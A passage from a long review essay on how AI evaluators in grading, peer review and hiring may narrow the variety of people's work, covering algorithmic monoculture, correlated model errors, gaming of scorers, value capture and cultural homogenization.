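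These are differences between scores, and two essays that both get a 4 for cohesion can argue opposite things. The extra variance in viewpoints means that essays differed more in how many viewpoints they covered, which can happen even if the class as a whole raised no new ones. Some of the fall in cohesion variance could come from the scorer. Rangel and Davalos found that language models tend to bunch their scores, and GPT-5 may have given a 4 to almost anything fluent. No students took part in the revisions, and real students might have rejected some of the changes.

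The college essays Moon and colleagues studied are better evidence of what people submit, but the changes over time may not all be due to AI. The US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023, which may also have changed what applicants chose to write about. Controlled experiments by the same team support AI as a cause. According to an opinion piece in To Vima, a Greek newspaper, students uploaded essays from before 2022 and had AI revise or replace them. Both versions had more varied words but less distinct ideas, and the replacements lost more distinctness than the revisions.

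Some writers may be moving away from AI style. *Writing in Symbiosis* compared Discord messages that 2,100 people posted before and after ChatGPT's release. It measured how much better a recent model predicted their text than a model trained only on older text did. By this measure, 18% of the people shifted clearly toward AI style, 21% stayed distinct from it or moved away, and 41% changed moderately. The rest fit none of these groups. Such a split could make the population more varied. But the recent model would also predict newer slang better, so the measure may partly reflect ordinary changes in language.

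### What evaluators select

An evaluator can narrow the range of work an institution accepts even if nobody adapts to it. The amount of narrowing depends on how strongly the evaluator's preference affects the score, and a mild preference has little effect. Suppose that a feature of style and the scores both follow bell curves, and that the institution accepts the top 20% of submissions. If the score depended only on that feature, the feature's variance among accepted work would be 22% of its variance among all submissions. If the feature and the score had a correlation of 0.3, the figure would be 93%.

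Some AI evaluators have strong preferences. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models? (2026)* had people and an AI evaluator compare pairs of stories, one by a reasoning model, which works through a task before answering, and one by an ordinary model. People chose the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, while the evaluator chose it in 59 of 60 pairs. If a magazine published the winners, the effective number of kinds of story would be 2.0 with the people's choices and 1.1 with the evaluator's, where 2 is an even mix of the two models' stories and 1 is stories from only one model. AI wrote all the stories, so the result may not apply to choices among stories written by people.

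Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and found that AI evaluators' scores followed the average human rating less closely when the raters disagreed. An institution that uses such scores to choose among divisive works may favor one group's taste without knowing it.

But human graders also find divisive work hard to score. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement (2026)*, a paper on evaluators of text that accompanies software, argues that researchers should check how well one person agrees with everyone else on the same items. On disputed items, an AI evaluator can agree with the majority more closely than the human raters agree with one another. Jiang and colleagues showed that AI scores are less dependable for such work, but not that replacing the AI with one human grader would help.

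People and AI can also both favor work whose ideas are more alike. In Moon and colleagues' study, human and AI raters judged the essays written after ChatGPT's release to be more creative, even when they considered many essays together, because the more varied vocabulary outweighed the less varied ideas. A college that selected for creativity this way could admit people with increasingly similar essays, whichever kind of rater it used.

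The most direct test of selection comes from peer review. *Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism* used data from a large computer science conference to simulate review panels with rising shares of AI reviewers. The AI reviews were more positive and more alike than the human ones. As the share of AI reviewers rose, the panels accepted more papers on applications and fewer on foundational or critical topics.

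This changes which topics succeed but need not reduce their overall variety. If a conference went from 50% foundational and 30% applied papers to 30% foundational and 50% applied, the effective number of topics would stay the same. The finding about critical work is more worrying because it matches the lower scores that Li, Gu and colleagues found for papers about the limitations of AI models. Both results suggest that AI reviewers would make critical work rarer.

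The mix of reviewers also affects the range of criticism. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compared different panels of three for 53 papers and counted the criticisms that only one panel member raised. All-human panels raised 11.5 of these per paper. The figure fell to 10.9 with one AI reviewer, 8.5 with two, and 3.1 with three. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, so panels that included them made fewer criticisms overall. Unique criticisms made up 45% of the total for all-human panels, 51% with one AI reviewer, 50% with two, and 24% with three, so by this measure variety fell only when the panel had no human reviewers.

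Actual reviews are also becoming more alike. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used an AI model to list the problems raised in each review and match those that appeared in more than one review of the same paper. Overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list, so two reviews that raise six and eight problems and share one have an overlap of 17%. At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. On average, a third review added 5.46 problems that the first two hadn't raised, down from 6.12.

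AI use probably explains part of this rise. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Having AI polish or rewrite old human reviews raised their overlap by less than one point, so shared style accounts for little of that gap. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Either the detector missed some AI use or reviewers were converging for another reason.

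### How far the evidence on assistants applies to evaluators

Adaptation makes people's work more alike only if they adapt to a common target, and reviewers who raise the same problems give authors one. In *Equilibrium effects of LLM reviewing*, Wilder argues that full AI reviews could distort authors' incentives in the long run by centralizing the evaluation of research. This is a prediction about how authors will respond, and there is much less evidence on that than on how AI assistants change text.

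The experiments on adaptation mostly report averages, which can shift without people becoming more alike. Goergen and colleagues found that people describe themselves to an AI as more analytical, but if everyone's rating rose by half a point, people would differ as much as before. The templates on Pearson's English test are a clearer case of work becoming more alike, since test-takers who memorize the same 200 words for an automated scorer will submit nearly the same essay. The rewritten conference papers also grew more alike, but supply could explain that change.

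People can use one AI system to get a better evaluation from another. In the caption experiment, for example, writers pasted in more text when they expected ChatGPT to judge them. Evidence about AI assistants applies directly to this kind of adaptation, because people who respond to an evaluator by using AI get similar text from it.

The size of the effect depends on how many people already use an assistant. Suppose AI-written texts resemble each other but not the texts people write themselves. If use rises from 10% to 20%, the share of pairs in which both texts come from AI rises from 1% to 4%, which would barely change the average similarity. If use rises from 50% to 60%, the share rises from 25% to 36%, an increase almost four times as large.

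The evidence on assistants applies much less to people who adapt without AI. Their work is most likely to become alike when they learn from the same source, such as a coaching school, a popular video or repeated scores from the same evaluator.

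## One evaluator for everyone, or many different ones

Someone who applies to ten employers may face the same evaluator ten times without knowing it. Researchers use the term monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, for many decision makers relying on one algorithm or on algorithms that make the same mistakes. In the opposite state, polyculture, they judge independently. If monoculture pushes people's work toward one style, institutions could reduce that pressure by using a greater variety of machines, without giving up machine judgment. Variety won't help much, though, if any machine judge creates much the same pressure.

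Most of the research is about hiring, and most of it covers how monoculture affects the quality of decisions rather than the work people submit.

### A more accurate ranking can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms can each gain by adopting a more accurate algorithm and still hire worse people overall. In a small example, three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to any employer. Two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A ranking is either right or exactly backward. Each firm's own ranking is right 70% of the time, independently of the other's. A vendor offers a ranking that is right 80% of the time, but both firms would get the same one.

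If both firms use the vendor's ranking, they hire the two best candidates, worth 12, 80% of the time and the two worst, worth 2, the other 20%, for an average of 10.0. If they use their own rankings, both are right 49% of the time, with hires worth 12, and both are wrong 9% of the time, with hires worth 2. In the remaining 42%, they disagree and hire the best candidate and the worst, worth 10. The average is then 10.26. The best candidate gets a job 91% of the time instead of 80%, because the second firm often hires them when the first one doesn't.

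Neither firm has a reason to keep its own ranking, though. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 5.13 | 4.82 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 5.82 | 5.00 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each gets 5.00 instead of 5.13. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow every driver down.

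Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two conditions, some more accurate shared ranking will have this effect, however accurate the firms' own rankings are. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on the same list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it chooses less accurately. Some standard models of ranking errors always meet these conditions, but others do not, and in one of those, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

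Their numerical examples show small losses. In one case, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the loss was about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm got 0.551 from the shared algorithm and 0.552 from separate human judgments. Larger losses are possible in theory, but a good enough algorithm removes them. In the example above, a shared ranking that was right 85% of the time would give the two firms 10.5.

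The advantage of independent judgment can be much larger in a market with many firms. Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, assume that each firm's score for an applicant is the applicant's true value plus an error. Under monoculture all the firms share one error, while under polyculture each firm makes its own. One offer is enough to get a job, so an applicant succeeds under polyculture if

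true value + largest error among the firms > cutoff.

When enough firms use different evaluators, almost everyone's largest error is about the same size, so errors stop affecting who clears the cutoff, and only the best applicants get jobs. Adding firms to a monoculture doesn't have this effect, because a strong applicant who gets a bad score gets the same score everywhere.

This result requires extreme errors to be rare, as they are on a bell curve. In later work, Peng and Garg found that firms in a polyculture hire at random when huge overestimates are common enough. They also tested the idea with census data. They trained simple models to predict who had a high income, each using only two facts about a person, and had five simulated firms use them to choose applicants. Giving the firms five different models beat all the single-model markets in 47 of 50 trials with Texan data, but in only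 19 of 50 with Californian data.

Applicants who succeed are better off under monoculture. In the theoretical model, anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm, so they can take the job they like most.

### Two evaluators with different favorite phrases

In these models, applicants don't adapt to the evaluator. The earlier example of a student with ten hours to prepare for an essay test shows what happens when people do. With one evaluator, the student earns 1 point for an hour of study and 1.5 for an hour spent learning the evaluator's favorite phrases. If there are two evaluators, A and B, with different favorite phrases, an hour of study adds 1 point to both scores, while an hour on A's phrases adds 1.5 points to A's score and nothing to B's.

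| How the student spends ten hours | Score from A | Score from B | Average | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A's phrases only | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Five hours on each set of phrases | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If a school averages the two scores, an hour spent learning phrases earns only 0.75 points, so the student should study. But suppose A and B work for different colleges, each of which accepts anyone who scores 12. A student who learns A's phrases gets into A's college, while one who only studies gets into neither. Gaming a single evaluator can still work when one acceptance is enough. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about employers. If the same phrases work on both evaluators, adding the second makes no difference.

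Partial overlap is more likely than either extreme. Suppose that A's phrases are worth a fraction r as much to B. An hour of them then adds this much to the average:

0.75 × (1 + r).

This is more than an hour of study adds whenever r is above one-third. Averaging more evaluators with the same overlap raises the threshold, but never above two-thirds. So averaging discourages gaming only if the evaluators reward quite different things. But abstracts rewritten to please one AI reviewer often scored higher with others too.

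Different evaluators may still keep work more varied, even where they fail to discourage gaming, since some students will learn A's phrases and others B's. In the earlier model of style, suppose writers are split at random between two targets one standard deviation apart, and each moves 30% of the way toward their target. The variance of their styles then falls to 51% of its original value, compared with 49% when everyone has the same target. Almost all of the narrowing in this model therefore comes from moving toward a target, whether or not writers share it.

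The number of targets matters more when people keep adapting. With one target, the variance eventually falls to zero. With two targets one standard deviation apart, it settles at 25% of its original value. If they are two standard deviations apart, it ends at its original value, although everyone then writes in one of only two ways.

### How much real models differ

Polyculture helps only if the evaluators make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 four-option questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a harder set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

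Models from the same company made more similar mistakes than models from different companies. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend continues, buying from several companies will protect less and less against shared mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and rated some of the same pairings themselves. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies correlated at about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models' own mistakes have in common, because an odd human rating counts as an error by both models.

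They then simulated a market of 20 firms that all advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If the firms used a variety of models, about 20% would get none, compared with only about 0.3% if each firm chose at random. Some of that 20% may have been rejected everywhere simply because they were unsuited to the job.

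The quality of the firms' hires depended on the models' accuracy as well as their variety. Firms made the worst hires of any arrangement that used AI when they all relied on the same model. They did best with recent models from several companies, which were more alike than models picked at random but also more accurate.

Whether models agree too much depends on how often we would expect independent models to agree. Two students who have never met will both fail the hardest questions on an exam, so they will agree more often than their overall grades would predict. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the same two kinds of question sets, accounting for each question's difficulty. The excess agreement shrank greatly, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than expected.

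But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, this method counts the questions they miss as hard, and the blind spot disappears from the results. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analyzed alone, and similarities appeared only when the comparison included other companies' models. The researchers cannot tell from their data whether the models think alike or merely find the same questions hard.

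Why the models agree makes little practical difference to an applicant. If an unusual résumé is hard for every model to judge, the applicant will get the same wrong score from all of them.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* gives a milder picture. It tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but people were rarely excluded with no recourse. Changing the prompt made even a single model's predictions somewhat more varied, so two employers that use the same model with different instructions are not a complete monoculture.

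*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the most relevant study for grading, compared how ordinary language models and decision models, which are cheaper and faster, score work with a rubric. The two kinds of model agreed with each other more than either agreed with the human raters, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Using a second judge to back up the first brought only small gains. Possible causes include shared training, an overly literal reading of the rubric and a tendency to avoid the top scores, but the data could not show which were responsible. A school that added a second AI grader to check its first might therefore get much less of a check than it expected.

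### Three million applicants and one vendor

Real hiring data across many employers is rare because each employer sees only its own applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such data from pymetrics, a company that scored how job applicants played short computer games. The data covers 3.37 million people who sent 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on how at least 50 people already doing that work played the games. The models did not recommend about 42% of applications, which usually meant rejection before anyone looked at them.

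Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the four decisions were independent and each had a 42% chance of rejection, about 3% would get none. Bommasani and colleagues made a more exact comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, and found more people rejected everywhere than chance would predict, however many applications they had sent. Only 522 people applied for ten positions, and 4% of them were rejected for all ten. Most applicants, 84%, applied only once.

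Some of this was unavoidable given how the system worked. The company kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for every application in that time. Forty-two of its models served more than one employer, so an applicant rejected by one of those employers was certain to be rejected by another that used the same model.

The rest could simply be because some applicants were weaker than others. Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this with data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, rejection by every employer was about as common as it would be if each employer decided independently. They therefore suggest that the excess in their own data may be distinctive to centralized scoring.

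That comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier researchers made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Independent employers would also repeatedly reject anyone who suited few of the jobs they applied for. Without a separate measure of ability, nobody can tell how much of the excess came from the shared vendor.

A simulation shows that the vendor's models differed from one another but did not make independent decisions. The company scored 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. Since nobody applies for every job, the simulation also limited applicants to jobs connected to those they had actually applied for. They then needed 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation. If the models' decisions had been independent, they would have needed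 10.

### The case for monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan think the critics have exaggerated the danger. Their first argument is that monoculture does not leave more people without work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left over whether the firms use the same system or different ones. An applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired its top candidate, the runner-up is the best one left for the second.

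They focus on who gets a job rather than who gets past the first screening. They argue that an applicant whom an algorithm rejects at screening still had a chance at the job, just as a team that misses the playoffs had a chance to win the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can give a person practice and confidence, but think that passing a screening is worth little to someone who never hears about it and doesn't get the job.

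Monoculture might still leave out different people than polyculture does. A single algorithm could rank every member of some group at the bottom, but 90 algorithms are much less likely to all do so. Hedden and Raghavan reply that under polyculture, a person can be left out without ranking last on any firm's list. Someone every firm ranks second won't be hired if each firm hires a different favorite. Which system is more dangerous for a group depends on how extreme the algorithms' biases are.

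They add that bias is easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in many. The pymetrics data supports this only in part, because central records help only if someone analyzes them in enough detail. Since one company held all the records, Bommasani and colleagues could examine hundreds of positions at once. In about 11% of the positions they could test, the models recommended Black applicants significantly less often than the most successful group, and at less than four-fifths of that group's rate, the usual American threshold for concern. Yet the company's own researchers had found no gap that large when they combined all the positions.

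The argument about a fixed number of jobs does not apply to schools. Unless a teacher grades on a curve, one student's low mark does not give anyone else a high one. If every teacher uses an evaluator that underrates a certain way of writing, a student who writes that way will do badly in every class. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this limit with the example of film awards, where one actor can win them all. The objection about exclusion therefore holds for grades and test scores. A narrower version holds for jobs, where monoculture doesn't leave more people out, but in Peng and Garg's model it more often leaves out the wrong ones.

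Another complaint is that a single evaluator takes away second chances, because a rejected applicant can't do better elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any sensible algorithm will respond to new skills and qualifications, and that second chances are more available to people with the time and money to apply widely. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model. These are good replies to the general complaint, but some real systems do block second chances. Applicants had to wait 330 days before they could replay pymetrics's games for another employer.

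On accuracy, Hedden and Raghavan agree that many independent judges together provide more information than one judge of the same quality. They propose combining the judges into an ensemble, a single algorithm that gives each candidate the average of the judges' scores. In their simulated market of 1,000 candidates, the ensemble chose the best people, polyculture did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did worse by a larger margin. An ensemble also discourages gaming, for the same reason that the student with two evaluators has to study when the school averages their scores.

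The simulation gave every algorithm independent errors, however, and real models don't have them. If n evaluators have errors of equal variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = variance of one evaluator's error × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

Averaging ten independent evaluators would reduce the variance by 90%. With the correlation of 0.65 from the résumé ratings, ten evaluators reduce it by about 32%, and adding more could never reduce it by more than 35%. Averaging would not reduce a preference that every model has to the same degree. The preference for AI prose is partly like this, since most of the models in the résumé and product experiments had it.

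An ensemble would also be difficult to run. Someone would have to collect the information each firm now gathers for itself, including personality tests or interviews that add little on their own. To include human judgment, the operator would need to ask every hiring manager about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of automating the decision. Hedden and Raghavan admit that an ensemble may not be feasible, but they expect competition to limit the damage without one, because a firm whose rivals all use the same algorithm can profit by looking for good candidates the algorithm misses.

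An ensemble also improves variety less than accuracy, because it still gives everyone a single target. Writers no longer benefit from phrases that only one member scores highly, but those who adapt will still move toward whatever the average rewards. Separate evaluators preserve several targets, but they let people pick one and game it. An institution that wants both honest effort and varied work can't get them just by choosing between the two arrangements.

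Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration perhaps the most compelling. A system that always picks what looks best on past evidence never collects the evidence that could show it was wrong about the rest. For example, if the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, a hiring platform may stop showing that person to anyone. With several separate systems, the candidate is more likely to get a chance somewhere. Hedden and Raghavan prove, in a simple model with two options, that over a long enough period a shared system is more likely than separate ones to leave society mistaken about which option is better.

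Firms can't all hire the same person, so most must go further down the list, which forces some exploration. Even so, in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms made better choices than one ordinary shared algorithm and revealed more about who was good. An ensemble that pooled all the starting information made even better choices than the separate algorithms and revealed about as much about the candidates. Large online platforms also try out uncertain options on purpose, which reduces the problem.

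In all these simulations, the candidates remain available in the next round. But authors may stop writing the kind of paper that a shared evaluator marks down. Even an evaluator designed to explore would then have few such papers to try, and no one would learn whether they were any good.

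## Whether less variety is a loss, and for whom

Premise 5, that narrowing is a loss, is often false. When a class learns to spell, its essays become more alike, but nothing of value is lost. To defend the premise, critics have to explain what variety is good for. They have at least four arguments, each for protecting something different.

### Groups that think differently

One argument is that groups solve problems better when their members think differently. Lu Hong and Scott Page introduced the best-known model of this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Grim, Singer and colleagues reproduced and then varied the model in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*.

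In a comparison by Grim and colleagues, problem solvers look for a high value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value from 1 to 100. Each solver has three numbers between 1 and 12. A solver with 12, 4 and 5 looks 12 points ahead, moves there if the value is higher, then tries 4 and 5 in the same way, and repeats this until none of the numbers helps. In a group, the next member continues from where the last one stopped. The nine solvers who did best alone reached an average value of 92.53 as a group, while nine picked at random reached 94.82. The random group did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

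The best solvers did worse together because their numbers were so similar. On one ring, all nine had both 12 and 4, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Grim and colleagues don't think this shows that diversity beats expertise. When the values on a ring were random, success on one ring barely predicted success on another, so the "best" solvers were mostly lucky. When neighboring points had similar values, skill carried over between problems, and groups of the best solvers beat random groups. Random groups won again when solvers could draw their numbers from a wider range. Mixed groups of experts and non-experts did particularly well when members searched together rather than in turn.

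Others reject the model's conclusion. Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* calls Hong and Page's arguments fundamentally flawed. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that the diverse group in their theorem generally includes the best solver, so the theorem does not compare diversity with ability. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diverse groups may sometimes do better, but that the models cannot reliably show when.

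Research on real teams gives only modest support to the idea that diverse teams perform better. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* notes that earlier meta-analyses, which pool many studies, found weak average effects. Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* reports that a new meta-analysis contradicts both the claim that diversity always helps and the claim that it does harm.

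For this argument to support premise 5, narrowing has to affect how people think, not just how they write. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that differences in expression reflect deeper differences in thinking. That may often be true, but in the college essays that Moon and colleagues studied, the words became more varied while the ideas became less varied. The argument is more convincing for peer review, where all-AI panels raised far fewer distinct criticisms than human panels.

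### Unusual work and discoveries

A scientific field can do well despite many weak papers if a few are outstanding. Suppose the value of 100 papers follows a bell curve. On average, the best will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If adaptation moves every paper's value 30% of the way toward the mean, the best will be only about 1.75 original standard deviations above it. The mean would have to rise by about 0.75 original standard deviations to make up the difference.

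This kind of narrowing makes the best paper worse and the worst paper better by the same amount. A field that builds on its best papers would therefore lose, while an airline whose safety depends on its worst inspection would gain.

The calculation assumes that papers more alike in style are also closer in value, but a paper in a standard format can still contain a brilliant idea. The danger is greater when evaluators affect what authors choose to study, which might happen if AI reviewers keep marking down papers about AI's limitations. An unusual paper also needs someone to recognize its worth, because it is unlikely to lead to a discovery if every reviewer, human or AI, rejects it.

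### A writer's own voice

Writing can also matter to the person who writes it. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) cites studies in which writing suggestions left people less satisfied and less likely to feel that the text was theirs. When Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise student essays, the models removed much of the first-person writing.

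A student who gives up a dry sense of humor to please an evaluator loses something even if the class's writing as a whole is as varied as before. This kind of loss matters less in an expense claim, where few people want to express themselves.

A recognizable voice also reveals information about the writer. Sourati and colleagues report that AI-generated text makes it harder to infer an author's characteristics, which they consider a loss. A job applicant who fears discrimination might welcome it.

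### Caring about the score itself

People may start by using a score as a guide and end up caring about the score itself. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) gives three conditions for this process: a person has rich values or is still developing them; their surroundings present a simplified version of those values, often a number; and that version comes to dominate their decisions without any adjustment. Nguyen describes two travelers in Europe who skipped operas and canceled dinners with friends because they had not met the step goals on their fitness trackers.

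A student can adapt to an evaluator without value capture. One student may want to write well and use the score as a rough guide, ignoring it when it seems wrong. Another may still believe that good writing is honest and surprising, but judge every draft by its score. Nguyen calls the second case "application capture", because the student's stated values stay the same while the metric determines how the student applies them.

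Nguyen's objection is that values taken from outside may not fit the person, even one who consents to them. Nguyen accepts outside values in general, since people learn most of their values from family, friends and teachers. But people normally adjust their goals by noticing what absorbs or bores them. Nguyen, for example, was miserable trying to climb ever harder routes and much happier looking for elegant ones. An institution's metric can't be adapted to each person in this way, because it has to mean the same thing to everyone who uses it. It does give people clarity and motivation, and Nguyen accepts that this trade is sometimes worth making.

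Involving people in designing the metric does not fully solve the problem. Nguyen helped colleagues set goals for defending their university's humanities departments. They chose targets for faculty numbers and racial diversity but left out creativity because they had no simple way to track it. Teachers who wrote a scoring rubric for a whole state could face the same difficulty.

AI evaluators fit this account only partly. Nguyen contrasts grades, which an administrator can average, with written comments, which a teacher can tailor to a future nurse or a future lawyer. A language model can write such comments for thousands of students at low cost, though students may ignore them if they also get a score. The experiments on adaptation measured how people wrote or described themselves over a short time, not what they came to care about, so they don't show whether AI evaluators cause value capture.

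### Law schools and their ranking

American law schools show how a measure can change institutions over many years. U.S. News & World Report magazine began ranking them annually in 1990. Selectivity made up a quarter of each school's score, and half of that came from its students' scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test. *Rankings and Diversity*, by Espeland and Sauder, draws on about 165 interviews with law school administrators, faculty and staff.

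Schools raised their median LSAT score in several ways. They offered scholarships to applicants just above the median, because several such students raise the median more than one outstanding student does. This left less money for applicants in financial need. Some schools also steered applicants with lower scores into part-time programs, whose students the ranking did not count until 2009. This was gaming, because the school looked more selective while teaching many of the same people.

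Other changes affected a school's purpose. One dean's school admitted students with good grades but low test scores, but the dean said it might stop for a couple of years because it was close to moving up a tier in the ranking. Another dean told new students to be proud that their school ranked near the bottom, because it took chances on people and sent graduates into public service.

According to Nguyen, a later book by Espeland and Sauder reports that most schools gave up their distinctive missions. Espeland and Sauder acknowledge that the interviews in *Rankings and Diversity* cannot establish how large the effects were. They also quote a president of the Association of American Law Schools who blamed accreditation rules and law firms' hiring habits as well as the ranking. The evidence that schools felt pressure to become alike is strong, but it doesn't show how much of the change the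 ranking caused.

The formula left schools more freedom than many of them used. Since only the median counted, a school could choose the lower half of its class by any criteria it liked. But the magazine also published scores for the top and bottom quarters of each class, which may have discouraged schools from doing so. Changing an evaluator's formula may therefore not be enough to restore variety if people also care how other published numbers make them look.

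Nguyen thinks that the schools mostly responded to incentives, while many applicants came to value the ranking itself. It is hard to tell from the outside which of the two is happening. One student told Espeland and Sauder that U.S. News was the only way to judge a school's prestige, but she or he also believed, perhaps correctly, that prestige would help throughout a legal career. Another student turned down a part-time place at a top-ten school for a fourth-tier school that offered a large scholarship and had a good reputation in the fields she cared about. Six years after graduating, she was happy practicing immigration and family law. Her case shows that applicants could resist the ranking, but not that most would have been happier if they had.

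### The case for more uniform work

Shared conventions save readers time. Nguyen's example is the hide, an old English unit for the amount of land that would support an average family. Its size depended on the soil and the weather, so only local people could judge it. Acres are less useful for judging how many people the land can feed, but a distant official can compare them without visiting the farms. Similarly, someone reading 300 scientific papers will get through them faster if every author describes the methods in the same place.

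Explicit standards can also help outsiders. A student whose parents never went to college can read a rubric or ask a chatbot what it means, but cannot easily learn a professor's unspoken tastes. The law school ranking gave applicants who knew no lawyers the same information as every other applicant.

The same case shows the limits of this argument, because a clear standard can still exclude people who could do the work. Many administrators told Espeland and Sauder that the LSAT favored wealthier applicants, who could pay for preparation courses. Espeland and Sauder also cite research on Black students whom law schools would have rejected if they had considered only grades and test scores. Of these students, 78% graduated.

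Defenders of AI evaluators can add that human gatekeepers enforced a single style long before machines did, as the formulaic placement essays at Brooklyn College in the 1980s suggest. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks replacing the machine with a person would restore variety. But students who wrote by formula for human readers may have lost something too, so this precedent doesn't show that uniformity is harmless.

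### A safety report, a proof, a personal essay and a novel

The strength of these arguments depends on the kind of work. In a safety report, a shared format is valuable because an engineer needs to find the faulty valve quickly, and the inspector's writing style hardly matters. But the findings must be free to vary. If inspectors learn that an evaluator rewards a standard list of hazards, they may stop looking for others.

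Style doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, and standard notation makes proofs easier to check. Variety of method is still useful, because the method used in a second proof of a known theorem may solve problems that the first method cannot. An evaluator that checks only whether each step is correct has little effect on which method people choose, but one that also rewards familiar approaches could discourage them from writing the second proof.

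When personal essays become more alike, readers lose as well as writers. Colleges ask for essays to learn about applicants what they can't learn from grades. If thousands of applicants describe a setback in the same polished way, the college learns less about each one. Sourati and colleagues cite research by Alvero and others in which AI-written application essays disproportionately reflected affluent applicants and varied less within groups. A chatbot may therefore help poorer applicants write in a style that wealthier ones already know, but make it harder for them to show how their lives have differed.

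The case for variety is strongest for novels. A reader loses a few hours to a bad novel, while a great one can last for centuries, so readers benefit from varied novels even if many experiments fail. Genre conventions are useful, and most people who buy a mystery want to find out who did it. But they can choose a different kind of book next time only if publishers have accepted one.

### Who bears the cost

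Agarwal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on writers from non-Western traditions. They had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write short texts in English about their favorite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Because GPT-4o only assisted with the writing and nobody scored the texts, the experiment is only indirect evidence about AI evaluators.

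The first festival the model suggested was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshiping the goddess Laxmi, while those who used it tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. Each group moved toward the other's usual style, but the Indians moved further.

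The leave emails are especially informative because they had no obvious cultural subject. A program that classified the emails as Indian or American was right 82.9% of the time when people wrote without AI and 60% when they wrote with it. Little of the difference between the groups remained with AI, since always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time (36 of the 65 people who wrote with AI were Indian).

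The Indian writers also worked faster with AI. They finished 35% faster, compared with 30% for the Americans, a difference small enough to be chance. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the Americans benefited more, as measured by time saved per accepted suggestion. The Indians accepted more suggestions and let the model write about 53% of their text, compared with 42% for the Americans, so they gave up more of their own wording for a similar gain in speed.

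These participants were mostly well-educated people who already worked online in English, so the results are better evidence about culture than about limited English. Non-native speakers as a group have more to gain from AI, because it gives them cheap help with their prose. AI polishing can also raise their scores from AI reviewers, although some detectors wrongly flag text they wrote themselves as AI-written.

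The closest evidence on dialect speakers is about speech, from research by Holliday and Reed, cited by Sourati and colleagues, in which people softened their accents for voice assistants. In writing, giving the same argument a lower score because it is in dialect would reflect the evaluator's preference on a test of historical reasoning, but not on a test of standard English.

People without AI tools lose most clearly when they compete for a fixed number of places, as in Xu and colleagues' simulated hiring. A free chatbot might remove much of the disadvantage, even if the employer uses a different one. It would not help applicants without reliable internet access or those who object to letting AI write for them.

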